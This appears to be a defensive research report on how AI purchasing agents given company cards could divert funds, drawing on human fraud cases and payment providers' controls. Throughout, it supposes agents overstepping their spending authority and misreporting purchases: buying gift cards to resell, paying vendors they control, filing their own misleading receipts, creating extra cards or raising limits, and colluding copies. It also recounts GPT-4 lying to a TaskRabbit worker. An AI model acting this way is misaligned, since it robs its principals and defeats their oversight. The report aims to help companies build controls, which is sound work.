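A closed-loop gift card works at one retailer or chain, while an open-loop card carries a network's brand, such as Visa, and works at most merchants. McKenzie, in *The secondary market in gift cards*, an essay on the payments industry, calls gift cards a form of privately issued money. In the United States, depending on the state, they expire slowly or never, or holders can exchange them for cash. Almost all issuers let anyone who has a card's number check its balance online. An agent can store that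 number, but it can't store a box of phones. The issuer of the agent's payment card can't tell a gift card bought at a supermarket from the supermarket's other goods, because the purchase normally reaches it under the supermarket's category code.

Some human cardholders drew cash. Jones (2021) describes a civilian Air Force employee who stole at least $1,157,540 and used cash advances on a government card to pay for a piano, a Harley-Davidson and family holidays. An agent can't put a virtual card into a cash machine, and Ramp blocks sellers of cash equivalents, so an agent is more likely to buy gift cards or goods to resell.

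### Cardholders who bought gift cards and goods

The clearest gift-card case involved two employees of a Washington nonprofit, according to the Justice Department's *Ex-Employee Sentenced in Theft of $333,000 From Her Former Non-Profit Employer*. Starting around January 2020, Laura Lee Dudley and Daniel Park used the corporate card to buy about $393,340 of gift cards, electronics and beauty products on Amazon. Staff had to log every purchase and upload an invoice, but the two left purchases out of the log, and Park made fake invoices for some of the others. A new chief financial officer exposed them by asking why the administration department was buying so much on Amazon.

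The nonprofit dismissed Dudley in May 2022. If the purchases continued until then, they averaged about $14,000 a month for 28 months. A cap of $2,000 a month would have limited the loss to about $56,000, an 86% reduction. But the finance chief noticed the volume of purchases, and a cap would have made the scheme harder to detect by reducing that volume.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Decatur VA worker stole money under nose of police chief* describes a smaller case, in which a secretary at a Veterans Affairs hospital in Georgia spent more than $88,000 over two years on prepaid gift cards and other questionable purchases. That is about $3,700 a month, less than two agents' budgets at the firm with 40 agents. Prosecutors charged her over only $2,300 of that spending.

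Other employees resold goods. Nextgov's *Prison sentence for GSA Advantage fraudster* (2016) reports that Roy Friend, a civilian employee of the Defense Department, and an accomplice resold equipment on eBay for about five years. Friend used a government card to place some 666 orders, about 11 a month, through the government's purchasing website and a government contractor. A list of permitted merchants would probably have allowed the orders, because both sellers were established government suppliers.

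Dustin Jagger, a logistics employee at a Veterans Affairs hospital in Cleveland, spent $198,184 of the hospital's money on iPhones, iPads and other goods. He kept some and sold others online, according to the Justice Department's *Former VA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Stealing Almost $200K*. Police stopped one of his buyers for a traffic violation in Indiana and found more than $29,000 worth of the electronics, which the buyer was taking to Chicago to resell.

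Luck also helped expose a scheme that didn't involve a payment card. Between 2021 and 2025, a contractor at the Justice Department obtained thousands of government phones that the department didn't need. He sold them to resellers for more than $1.3 million, according to Fox 5 DC's *DOJ contractor sentenced in $1.3M scheme involving government phones*. The investigation began after a woman in Kentucky alerted the department.

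These cases show that conversion can continue for years, but they don't show how long it usually lasts, because prosecutors rarely announce small schemes that employers stopped early, and undetected schemes are never announced. In the nonprofit and Cleveland cases, though, regularly comparing purchases with genuine needs could have exposed the scheme much sooner. Home Depot found a large theft through a similar check, when its gift-card team noticed that ledger balances didn't match. An employee had stolen about 8,325 gift cards worth $4.1 million in under 18 months, according to the Justice Department.

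### What the official fraud figures count

Official figures on gift-card fraud mostly cover outsiders who trick members of the public. EMARKETER's *Gift cards remain a top holiday gift* cites US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) data showing losses of $198.8 million in the first three quarters of 2025, up from $158.4 million a year earlier. At that rate, the full-year total would be about $265 million, less than 2% of the $15.9 billion in fraud losses that consumers reported to the FTC for 2025, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. The FTC told Congress in March 2026 that credit cards were the payment method victims reported most often in 2025, although EMARKETER gives gift cards as the most reported method.

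The figures come from complaints, so they miss people who never complain. Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, reports that the FTC puts the true losses of older adults between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. The complaints also provide almost no information about insiders, because a nonprofit whose employee buys gift cards on its account would normally go to the police rather than a consumer complaints database. A company therefore can't use the $198.8 million to estimate how often a trusted cardholder, human or AI, would do the same. The number does suggest that criminals find gift cards a convenient way to receive stolen money.

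A thief with stolen card numbers also has to keep finding new ones, which an agent doesn't need to do because its budget renews every month. The Justice Department's *Georgia Man Sentenced to 4.5 Years in Federal Prison* describes a man who used 318 stolen numbers to buy gift cards at Lowe's hardware stores in 28 states, causing a loss of $587,626. That is an average of about $1,850 per number, a little less than one agent's monthly budget.

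### The price of conversion

Gift cards usually resell for 60% to 90% of their face value, with cards for large general retailers near the top, according to The Penny Hoarder's consumer guide *8 Best Ways to Sell Gift Cards for Cash*. DollarSprout's *5 Best Places to Sell Gift Cards for Cash* lists sample quotes from three of the larger sites, which offered between $19.38 and $21.50 for $25 cards from Starbucks, Target and Walmart, or 78% to 86%. Consumer Reports found exchange sites that advertised up to 92%.

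McKenzie attributes the differences to who wants the cards. Builders buy Home Depot cards at a small discount because they need timber anyway, while cards for specialist clothing shops sell far below face value. The resale site takes a profit, so the seller gets less than the next buyer pays.

Resale prices for goods are harder to find, because announcements of prosecutions give what the employer paid, not what the buyers paid. According to the American Economic Association's description, Offenberg (2007), in *Markets*, compared the final prices of gift cards sold on eBay with their face value. The study concluded that the loss was substantial, though perhaps smaller than the loss on physical gifts. Someone buying goods to resell would choose better than a relative buying a present, so the loss on new iPhones may be modest.

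At the firm with 40 agents, the discount reduces what the agents gain by diverting money. The table assumes that they convert all the money into gift cards, sell the cards at The Penny Hoarder's prices and rent H100 chips at $2.74 an hour.

| Amount diverted | Cash at 60% of face value | Cash at 90% of face value | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's whole budget, one month: $2,000 | $1,200 | $1,800 | 440–660 |
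| 5% of all 40 budgets, six months: $24,000 | $14,400 | $21,600 | 5,300–7,900 |
| All 40 budgets, one month: $80,000 | $48,000 | $72,000 | 17,500–26,300 |

The firm still loses the full amount on the left. The discount protects it only indirectly, because agents that wanted $24,000 in cash would have to divert between $26,700 and $40,000. At $100 a purchase, that means 267 to 400 charges instead of the 240 needed without a discount, which gives a reviewer more chances to find one.

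An agent would probably get less than these prices. They come from lawful markets, and a seller who can't prove who they are would have to accept less or find no buyer. But the discount applies only if the agent needs cash. It can spend a computer shop's gift card on a computer at full value, and it can use an open-loop card at most merchants without reselling it. Companies therefore have the most reason to block their agents from buying open-loop cards.

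### Checks at the point of purchase

US rules on prepaid cards do little at this scale. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) explained in guidance on its *Final Rule* (2011) that providers and sellers of some prepaid products must keep customer records, report suspicious activity and run anti-money-laundering programmes. The rule does not cover closed-loop cards that hold no more than $2,000 on any day, and that limit applies per card, not per buyer. It also does not cover open-loop cards up to $1,000 a day, unless they work abroad, let users transfer money to one another or accept reloads from outside the banking system.

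A shop avoids the duties of a seller if it has reasonable procedures to prevent sales of more than $10,000 of prepaid value to one person in a day, and if customers can't use its cards before an identity check that the rule requires. The firm's 40 agents together can spend about $2,700 a day on average, so even if every budget were diverted, the total would seldom come near $10,000 in a day. The rule is meant to prevent money laundering and doesn't affect ordinary gift-card purchases.

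Newer state gift-card laws are aimed at scams. Nawrocki (2026), in *More States Are Tightening Their Gift Card Regulations*, counts 22 states that introduced bills on gift-card fraud in 2025, up from eight in 2024. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), Maryland and New Jersey require warning notices in shops and online. Such notices help a customer whom a scammer is coaching over the phone. They might also stop an agent that a scammer had talked into buying cards, if the agent read and heeded them, but they wouldn't deter an agent that wanted the cards for itself.

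EMARKETER reports that Maryland also requires tamper-evident packaging that hides the activation codes, and that Target's cashiers now add the security label to each card at the till. These measures protect physical cards, which someone has to pick up in a shop. They don't cover digital gift cards, which arrive as codes, usually by email.

Item-level purchase data would identify a gift card, but the agent may have used the code before the data arrives. The company could still freeze the payment card and ask the retailer to cancel any unspent balance. The data has to come straight from the retailer, because a buyer can fake an invoice, as Park did.

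### Checks that need a body or an identity document

Goods need a delivery address. Dudley and Park had their parcels sent to the office and to their homes, and Park, one of the few people working in the office during the pandemic, collected Dudley's. An agent has no home and can't accept a parcel in person. If its job is to restock warehouses, the company can have its suppliers deliver only to those warehouses. For customer orders such as order 8821, the address changes every time, so separate software would have to compare the delivery address with the one the customer gave.

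Resale sites check identity closely. McKenzie explains that they do this because someone who sells a gift card still knows its number and could spend the balance after being paid, not because of regulation. A site might confirm that a seller who claims to be a teacher appears on a school's website, and might ask for a selfie with a payslip. Some sites also ask for identity documents. The sites generally pay by bank transfer, PayPal or cheque, which requires an account in somebody's name. Pawnbrokers and corner shops may ask fewer questions, but they deal face to face.

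Some dealers ignore the rules. The Justice Department's *Tampa Gift Card King Sentenced To Prison* describes a Florida shop that bought gift cards for a percentage of their value from 2014 to 2019, knowing that some were stolen. Florida required such dealers to register, hold second-hand goods for 15 days and report every purchase to a database. The owner broke all three rules and resold more than $10 million of cards, partly to unsuspecting buyers on well-known resale sites. So identity checks make conversion slower and more expensive, but a determined seller can find a dealer who skips them.

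An agent could get past any of these checks if a person acted for it. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes a safety test in which the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment. Researchers operated the website for the model, so the test shows that it could deceive a worker but is weaker evidence that it would have hired one unaided. Today's agents are far more capable, and those that run Andon Labs' shop and café already direct people as part of their job.

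No public case appears to show an agent recruiting someone to collect diverted goods or sell diverted gift cards. The human cases suggest that this could work but would be risky. Friend, Dudley and Jagger all relied on another person, and the buyer stopped in Indiana had the stolen goods with him. A helper would also want to be paid, which would add to the loss from selling at a discount.

An agent that could pay a business under its own control would avoid all of this, because the payment itself would deliver the money.

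## Can an agent pay a vendor that it controls?

An AI agent can pay a vendor it controls if the card's rules allow payments to that vendor, because the issuer doesn't know who owns the businesses it pays. Setting up the vendor is harder, since a real person or company has to pass identity checks before a business can take card payments.

### Billing schemes

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), defines a billing scheme as one in which a person makes their employer pay invoices for fictitious goods or services, inflated prices or personal purchases. The vendor can be a shell company, which exists on paper but does no real business. An employee can also steer purchases to a real business in which they have a hidden interest. ACFE classes this self-dealing as a conflict of interest, a form of corruption.

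Suppose one of the firm's 40 agents pays $100 a month to a vendor registered as a seller of computer equipment, and nothing arrives. The issuer approves the payment because it is within the $2,000 monthly cap and the vendor's category code is permitted. A lock on named merchants would stop the payment only if the vendor wasn't on the list. The vendor would keep nearly the whole $100 after card fees, whereas a gift card would have to be resold at a discount. Software that checks for overcharging would have no overcharge to detect.

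### Two invoice frauds

The closest human parallel is the case of Kayricka Wortham, an operations manager at an Amazon warehouse in Georgia. She could approve both new vendors and their invoices, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia, in *Mastermind of $10 million Amazon fraud scheme sentenced to 16 years*. She gave details of fake vendors to unwitting subordinates, who entered them into Amazon's system, and then approved the vendors and their invoices herself. Wortham and her accomplices submitted more than $10 million in invoices, and Amazon paid about $9.4 million.

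The payments ran from about January to June 2022, according to the same office's *Jury convicts owner of Amazon delivery business for fraud schemes*. Prosecutors charged Wortham and her partner, Brittany Hudson, that September. Neither announcement explains how the scheme was discovered. Wortham received a 16-year sentence, and a jury convicted Hudson in March 2026.

A spending cap would have greatly reduced the loss. Amazon lost about $1.6 million a month, while the firm's 40 agents can spend $80,000 a month between them. Even if they spent all of it on fake invoices, they would need almost ten years to lose as much as Amazon did in six months.

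A larger fraud came from outside the victim companies. Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, registered a company in Latvia with the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer. The manufacturer's customers then received emails that appeared to come from it, with instructions to pay what they owed into his company's accounts. Between about 2013 and 2015, two US internet companies sent him more than $120 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*. Prosecutors didn't name the victims, but Fortune (2017) identified them. Google lost $23 million and Facebook lost $99 million, according to court documents reported by The Daily Beast.

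Lithuanian authorities arrested Rimasauskas in March 2017, about two years after the payments ended. The court ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution. The customers owed the manufacturer money for genuine goods, so checking that the goods had been ordered and delivered would not have exposed the fraud. To catch the fraud, someone had to notice that the bank account belonged to a different company.

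### What fraud examiners found

ACFE's study covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. Billing schemes appeared in 508 of them (21%), with a median loss of $90,000 and a median duration of 14 months. That is about $6,400 a month, slightly more than three agents' monthly budgets. If the 40 agents diverted 5% of their budgets to a fake vendor for 14 months, the firm would lose $56,000.

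ACFE's figures on how frauds were first detected combine all types of fraud and don't list billing schemes separately. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. No other method accounted for more than 5%.

Employees provided 55% of the tips, and customers 21%. A company whose agents do most of the buying has fewer employees who might notice something odd. An agent also wouldn't show the most common warning sign, living beyond one's means, which 39% of the fraudsters displayed. Wortham and Hudson, for example, bought a Lamborghini and a house worth nearly $1 million. Customers would still complain if their orders didn't arrive, but fake purchases for the company's own use would leave no customer waiting for an order.

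Automated monitoring may therefore matter more for agents than it has for people. The frauds it exposed had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 12 for those exposed by tips. At $4,000 a month, ending a fraud five months sooner would save the firm $20,000. However, the gap may exist only because monitoring is better at catching the kinds of fraud that are easy to catch early.

The sample is the 2,402 usable responses out of 10,276. ACFE asked its members to describe the largest fraud each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and it accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. The 21% is therefore a share of large, solved cases and doesn't measure how many companies have a fake vendor. The median loss is probably too high for a typical scheme, because each examiner chose their largest case. The median duration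 may be too short, because the sample excludes undiscovered schemes.

### What an agent would need

To receive card payments, a vendor needs a bank account and a merchant account with an acquirer or payment facilitator, which is supposed to check the business. An agent has no passport or Social Security number, so it would need someone else's identity, with or without that person's knowledge. Even Wortham, who could approve vendors herself, relied on two colleagues to supply names and Social Security numbers, some of them stolen, for more vendors. Prosecutors have charged seven people in the case, which suggests how many helpers a scheme of this size can involve.

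In 2026, firms began to let agents do much of the administrative work of starting a business. In April, the fintech company Meow launched a service that lets an agent open a business bank account, issue cards, send and receive payments and manage invoices, according to The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026). In May, Meow added company formation. Meow's chief executive, Arvanaghi, writes in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026) that each agent can run its own company, with its own account and card.

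The account's legal holder is still a verified person or company, not the agent, according to Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*. By default, a transfer that the agent starts needs the same approval as one that an employee starts. Meow's customers can loosen these rules, and The Next Web gives the example of an online shop that chooses higher limits and fewer approval steps.

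These safeguards protect Meow's customer from its own agent, but they offer less protection to another company whose agent pays that customer. If the customer is an accomplice, or has left an agent to run the business and rarely looks at the account, the payment would look like an ordinary sale. The bank would have a name on record, which would help investigators trace the money after someone reported the fraud.

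An agent could also open an account in the company's name and pay into it with the company card. The company would still own the money, and its records would show both payments. But the money would then be subject only to the new account's limits, not the card's. A company can close this gap by treating payments to its own subsidiaries as transfers that need a person's approval.

ClawBank, a less established firm, makes stronger claims. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that ClawBank's agent Manfred formed a US company, obtained a federal tax number and held an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. ClawBank called this the first such filing an AI had completed autonomously. The claim concerns who did the paperwork and doesn't show that an agent could pass a bank's identity checks without a person behind it.

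Delaware, where many US companies register, is considering a legal form for businesses that an agent manages. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company with a single responsible owner, a minimum amount of capital and a log of its activities. It would operate only in a supervised trial and would have to tell anyone it dealt with that it was a test entity. That disclosure would help a buyer identify an agent-run vendor, but a dishonest operator could avoid it by using an ordinary company. Nay argued in 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an agent from running one. Both he and Patibanda-Sanchez have an interest in the plan, since he runs the firm leading the work and she is Delaware's Secretary of State.

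An agent might be able to divert money through a vendor it doesn't control. If another copy of the same model ran the vendor's business, and both copies shared an aim that their principals didn't, one could overpay the other and a check for common ownership would find nothing. The money would belong to the vendor's owner, so the second agent would still have to get it past its own principal's controls. Nobody appears to have reported a case of this, or of an agent secretly controlling a vendor that it paid.

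### Separation of duties

Companies have long guarded against billing schemes through separation of duties, in which the person who approves a vendor doesn't order from it, confirm deliveries or approve its invoices. Wortham could approve both vendors and invoices, so one person's decision was enough to release the money.

Dividing the tasks isn't enough if everyone relies on the same source. Wortham's subordinates entered the vendors separately, but they copied the details she gave them. Dividing the tasks also fails when people collude. At least two people were involved in 49% of ACFE's cases. The median loss was $55,000 with one person, $125,000 with two, and $324,000 with three or more. In the Amazon case, one of the accomplices worked in loss prevention, the department meant to stop theft.

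Agents that run on the same model may do the equivalent of colluding without planning to, because they can share the model's blind spots, as they did in Project Vend. A company that uses one agent to buy and another to approve should give the second agent different information, and preferably use a model from another developer. For simple checks, such as whether a vendor is on the approved list, an ordinary program is better still, because nobody can persuade it to make an exception. A person should decide which vendors join the list. If the agents proposed five new vendors a month and each took an hour to check, this would take five hours a month.

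### Matching orders, receipts and invoices

In a three-way match, a company pays an invoice only if the invoice matches both the purchase order and a record that the goods arrived. This would catch the vendor that charges $100 for nothing, provided the record came from the warehouse. With card payments, the merchant usually gets its money before the goods arrive, so the match detects the loss instead of preventing it.

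An inflated price can also pass the match. Suppose an agent orders a keyboard for $99 from a vendor it controls when other shops sell the same one for $79. The order, delivery and invoice all agree, and the company receives a working keyboard. An agent that made 20 such purchases a month would divert $400 a month, and 40 agents doing the same would divert $16,000. The company would have to compare prices across sellers to notice. This is easy for a keyboard but hard for a service such as consultancy, which has no standard price and no delivered goods to count.

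### Checking the supplier

A company can also check a supplier before paying it for the first time, then lock the card to approved suppliers with Visa's supplier validation. But checking that the business existed wouldn't have exposed Rimasauskas, because his company was properly registered, and comparing names would have found a match. His victims needed to compare the bank details with those they already held and confirm any change with a known contact at the manufacturer.

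Checking for a hidden interest is harder. A company can compare its vendors' addresses and bank accounts with those of its staff to look for shell companies that employees own. An agent has no home address or relatives, so this comparison could reveal only an accomplice on the payroll. Checking who asked for the vendor is more useful. If only agents proposed it and no employee can explain what it supplies, the company should investigate before paying it again.

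### When an agent documents its own purchases

In ACFE's cases, 39% of fraudsters created fake physical documents and 28% created fake electronic ones. An agent that both makes purchases and records them doesn't have to deceive a separate bookkeeper.

With Ramp's agent cards, the buying agent also files the receipt, memo and accounting code. This saves staff a tedious job, and an honest agent's records are probably more complete than an employee's. Stripe suggests that agents also monitor and reconcile purchases "without manual oversight". Its guide calls both the buyer and the reviewer "your agent" and doesn't advise companies to keep them separate.

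A reviewer with no other source for a fact has to judge the agent on evidence the agent supplied. Making a second agent the reviewer doesn't help if it reads only the first agent's receipt and memo. If the first agent controls the vendor, it also controls some of the outside evidence.

| Question | What the buying agent files | Outside evidence | Is it still reliable if the agent controls the vendor? |
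|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the money? | Receipt | Merchant name and code in the issuer's record | Partly, because neither identifies the owner |
| How much did the company pay? | Receipt | Settled amount in the issuer's record | Yes |
| What did it buy? | Receipt and memo | Item-level data from the merchant | No, because the vendor writes it |
| Why did it need the purchase? | Memo and accounting code | The customer's order or a request from staff | Yes, if the agent can't create or edit orders |
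| Did the purchase arrive? | Nothing | Warehouse count or the customer's confirmation | Yes |

Stripe's suggested scan for unfamiliar businesses uses the issuer's records, which the agent can't edit. It could flag a fake vendor's first charge, but the vendor would no longer be unfamiliar after six monthly payments. If a reviewer approved the first charge because of the agent's memo, the later ones would look normal. For new vendors, the reviewer should contact whoever was supposed to receive the goods or use the service instead of relying on the memo.

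## Who can create a card or raise a budget?

A budget limits an agent's spending only if the agent can neither change the limit nor create more cards. If an agent has a $2,000 monthly limit and a key that lets it edit the card, it can raise the limit. If it can issue itself a second card, it may get a second limit.

### Where providers add up spending

Providers set limits at several levels, and the level determines which charges count toward the same limit. Stripe counts charges by card and by cardholder, and Wise's *Spend Limits* describes a similar rule, in which a cardholder's daily or monthly limit applies across all their cards. Ramp counts by fund. Brex's *Create Spend Limit* lets a program create a limit and place it under a parent budget. Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026) adds a ceiling for each agent and another for the whole account, and the tightest limit applies.

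| Level | Charges that count together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Purchases on one card and on any card it replaced | Stripe |
| Cardholder | Purchases on all of one holder's cards | Stripe, Wise |
| Fund | Purchases drawn on one pot of money | Ramp |
| Agent | Payments that one agent starts | Meow |
| Company account | Purchases on all the company's cards | Stripe's prepaid balance |

Above these levels is the issuing programme, the arrangement with a bank and a card network under which a company issues its cards. The provider sets some of the rules at this level. For example, Stripe caps each authorisation at $10,000, and a Ramp customer has to ask Ramp's support team for a higher ceiling on agent cards. These rules would be the hardest for an agent to change, because none of the company's keys can alter them. But Stripe's cap limits only the size of each purchase, not total spending.

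A company can also misread which payments a limit counts together. Dakota, whose platform lets agents send digital dollars, offers a monthly cap across all payees and a monthly cap for each payee. With three payees, a shared cap of $10,000 allows $10,000 a month, while a cap of $10,000 per payee allows $30,000. Adding a fourth payee raises that second total to $40,000 without any change to the cap, so anyone who can add payees under a per-payee cap can raise the budget.

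### Ten cards at $500 a day

A new Stripe card has a default limit of $500 a day, or $15,000 over 30 days. That is more than seven times the monthly budget of one agent at the firm with 40 agents. If an agent has ten such cards, the total it can spend depends on whether its cardholder has a limit.

| Limit on the cardholder | Most that Stripe would approve in a day | Most in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
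| None | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| $500 a day | $500 | $15,000 |
| $2,000 a month | $2,000 | $2,000 |

With the $2,000 limit, the ten cards could use up the month's budget on the first day, but an eleventh card would add nothing.

The $500 default protects a company that forgets to set a limit. An agent that creates a card can give it a higher limit, but the cardholder's limit still applies. If the agent can also register new cardholders, it can get around that limit too, and only the company's prepaid balance caps total spending. Ten cards each charged $500 a day would empty a $50,000 balance in ten days.

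Changing a limit can also restart the count of what an agent has spent. At Dakota, a mandate is the rule that sets what an agent may pay. Suppose an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the company raises the limit to $20,000. If the company amends the mandate, the agent has $11,000 left. If it cancels the mandate and creates a new one, the count starts from zero, so the agent could spend $29,000 that month. Dakota introduced amendments for this reason. On Stripe, a replacement card does not restart the count, but an unrelated new card has its own count, which is another reason to put the main limit on the cardholder.

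### Restricted keys and permission scopes

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each command to prove which account it acts for. A restricted key carries a list of permissions, often called scopes, and the provider refuses any command outside the list. Stripe's *API permissions reference* lists the permission each command needs. For example, issuing_card_read lets a program look up cards, and issuing_card_write lets it create them.

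Cardholders and issuing programmes have separate permissions, issuing_cardholder_write and issuing_program_write. A company can give an agent's key only the card permission, and the cardholder's limit will still cover every card the agent creates for that cardholder.

The card permission, issuing_card_write, is broad, though. It lets an agent create cards, change their limits, and freeze or unfreeze them. Stripe suggests that agents freeze a card after a suspicious charge and adjust its limit as spending approaches it. Its sample lowers the monthly limit from $500 to $400. Both tasks require issuing_card_write, so a company that wants an agent only to tighten controls also gives it the power to loosen them.

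The permission also covers a type of command, not particular cards. As far as Stripe's list shows, a key that can create a card for one cardholder can create one for any of the firm's 40. In the worst case, a single agent could then divert all 40 cardholders' limits combined, or $80,000 a month. The company can avoid both problems by keeping the key in a small program that it controls, which the agent can ask only to freeze a card or to issue one for an existing order.

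Stripe also runs a server that offers its commands to AI agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The methods that Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists for all users only read card data, but if a company's account has access to the commands for creating cards, Stripe lets an agent create both cards and cardholders. Such an agent could give itself a new card under a new cardholder, so a company that wants agents to issue cards should withhold the permission to create cardholders.

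From December 2026, Stripe's tool server refuses full-access keys. An agent must use either a key made for agents, which the company can restrict to the permissions the agent needs, or a 14-day session that a person has authorised. Administrators can also switch off the tool server for their whole team. The change doesn't cover programs that send commands to Stripe directly, so a company could still give an agent that works this way a full-access key by mistake.

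Companies also need to control who gives out API keys. At Increase, only administrators and owners have access to them, and only an owner can change the settings that require two people to approve a transfer or a change to the team.

### How much authority agents get

| Provider | Can an agent create a card? | Who sets the card's limit? | What limits the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Yes, with the card permission | Anyone with the card permission, including the agent | The cardholder's limit and the prepaid balance |
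| Ramp | Yes, for one purchase at a time | The agent, up to the fund's ceiling | The funds its user may draw on |
| Mercury | Yes, but not one it can spend with | A person, for agent cards | The limits on the agent cards that people created |
| Meow | Yes, if the company switches this on | The agent, when it issues the card | The agent's ceiling and the account's |

According to Ramp's *Identity*, an agent acts with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection, and that user can choose full or read-only access. Ramp's *User roles overview* explains that administrators and owners can issue spending authority, while ordinary employees can only request it. The same agent can therefore do more when an administrator connects it than when an employee does. An employee with five funds of $2,000 a month gives the agent access to $10,000 a month, even if its job needs only one fund.

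Ramp is testing a narrower arrangement in which an agent has its own identity. An administrator names an employee as the agent's owner and gives the agent one or more custom roles, and the agent can do only what those roles allow. This separates the agent's authority from any employee's, but the company has to write the roles carefully.

A fund's ceiling may also not cover every payment. Ramp's *Payments* describes purchases through x402, a method for paying a website that answers a request with a demand for payment. These purchases draw on a separately funded wallet, and Ramp warns customers not to assume that the controls on cards and funds apply in the same way. A company that uses both has to add the wallet's balance to the fund's ceiling to work out how much an agent could divert.

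Mercury doesn't let an agent both create a card and use it. An agent can create ordinary virtual cards through Mercury's API, but it can't read their numbers. It can read the numbers of agent cards, but only a person can create those cards or loosen their restrictions. Mercury's stated reason is that an agent might make "a ton of cards" and spend on all of them at once. Companies can't turn these protections off.

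This is the firmest separation among the four providers. It still depends on the difference between a person and an agent, which Mercury enforces by allowing these changes only in its web and mobile apps. Some agents can operate a web browser, and one working in a browser where an employee with card permissions is logged in to Mercury might be able to use the app as that employee. The company should keep such logins off any computer the agent controls.

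Meow lets the agent create a card and choose its monthly cap, but gives it only a reference to the card. The customer retrieves the real number from Meow's dashboard. In one of Meow's examples, an agent issues a card with a $5,000 monthly cap for a software subscription. Ten such cards would allow $50,000 a month. A daily ceiling of $10,000, another of Meow's examples, would spread that spending over at least five days, so the company would need to notice within the week to stop it.

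Privacy.com, a virtual-card service, offers a connector for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* lists tools for creating a card, reading its number, changing its spending limit and unpausing it. An agent with all of these tools has every power that Mercury separates. If Claude asks for permission first, the user can still refuse a tool call, but the safeguard is then the user's approval, whereas Mercury builds it into the card system.

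### Keys within an agent's reach

An agent's permissions restrict it only while it uses its own key. Ramp tells customers who run agents on a remote computer to log in locally, copy the session file over, and treat it like a credential. The session keeps renewing if the agent uses it at least once in each 24-hour window, although Ramp's connections expire after 30 days. If the file belongs to an administrator, anything that can read it has that administrator's access.

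In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that AI models can now compromise a hardened test network with no active defenders. Keys that can create cards or raise budgets are therefore poorly protected if they are stored where an agent works.

Mercury lets companies restrict API requests to chosen internet addresses. This helps against an outsider who steals a key, but an agent on the approved computer already has the right address. It is safer to keep any key that can create cards or raise limits on a separate machine and give the agent a key without those permissions.

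### Budgets that agents pass on

An agent may hand part of its work to other agents. A purchasing agent with a $2,000 monthly budget might start four helpers, each with some authority to spend. The total stays within $2,000 only if something outside the agents counts what all five spend.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes signed permission tokens that record what an agent may do and the most it may spend. These are different from the substitute card numbers that card networks issue to agents. An agent that delegates work can narrow the permissions in a token but can't widen them, so an agent with a $5 ceiling can give a specialist a ceiling of $1 but not $6.

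That ceiling applies to each token separately, so the first agent could give ten specialists $1 each, and every token would be valid although the total was $10. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents. The system rejected all 600 attacks in his tests, including forged tokens and attempts to widen permissions, but none of the six kinds of attack involved spending the same budget twice.

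*AESP* (Wang, 2026) closes this gap by taking each helper's limit out of the parent agent's remaining budget. If the purchasing agent has spent $500 of its $2,000, it has $1,500 left to divide. It could reserve $1,000 for one helper and $500 for another, leaving nothing for a third. The system also deducts each helper's purchases from the parent's budget, so the whole group can't exceed the first agent's limit. Raising a budget requires the owner's fingerprint or face scan, and a parent agent can't approve a helper's request.

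The protocol is designed for cryptocurrency payments, where a program signs each payment with a secret key. Wang acknowledges that an agent with direct access to this program could bypass the budget check, so the protocol's guarantee depends on agents having no such access.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, also keeps the count outside the model. Each helper's count starts at what its parent has already used, and its limits can only shrink. His proof covers a single chain of delegation, from a person to an agent to its helper. A company running several helpers in parallel would also have to make them share one count.

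Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, define a conserved budget as one in which the following sum holds throughout:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money in transit is moving from one agent to another. Reserved money is set aside for a payment that hasn't gone out, and quarantined money covers a payment whose outcome is unknown. Committed money is spent, and forfeited money is written off because nobody could establish what happened to the payment. A $2,000 budget might consist of $1,200 available, $300 in transit, $100 reserved, $100 quarantined and $300 committed.

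The paper's example shows why the quarantined part matters. A company authorises two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost. The controlling software treats A's payment as failed and returns its allowance to the pool, and B uses it for another payment. Then A's payment goes through. The company has made three payments after authorising only two, although each step looked reasonable at the time.

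Zhu and Wang would keep A's allowance quarantined until there is proof that the payment succeeded or can no longer happen. A timeout alone would never release it. They acknowledge that this can leave money idle, sometimes permanently. They tested the design with formal checks and simulated crashes, not in a working payment business. The design also assumes that agents can't pay by any other route.

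A card issuer avoids much of this difficulty because it keeps the count centrally. If the company puts the cards of the purchasing agent and its four helpers under one Stripe cardholder with a $2,000 monthly limit, it doesn't matter which of them buys first, except that Stripe's totals can lag by up to 30 seconds. A merchant might still claim the money from a lapsed hold after the company has given it to another agent. The company can avoid this by counting the money as spent until the merchant confirms that it has cancelled the order.

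## What do Visa's and Mastercard's agent credentials add?

Visa's and Mastercard's agent credentials let the card network check that a payment comes from a registered agent and fits an instruction that a person approved. They don't show that the purchase serves the agent's principal, and few of their limits apply to total spending over time.

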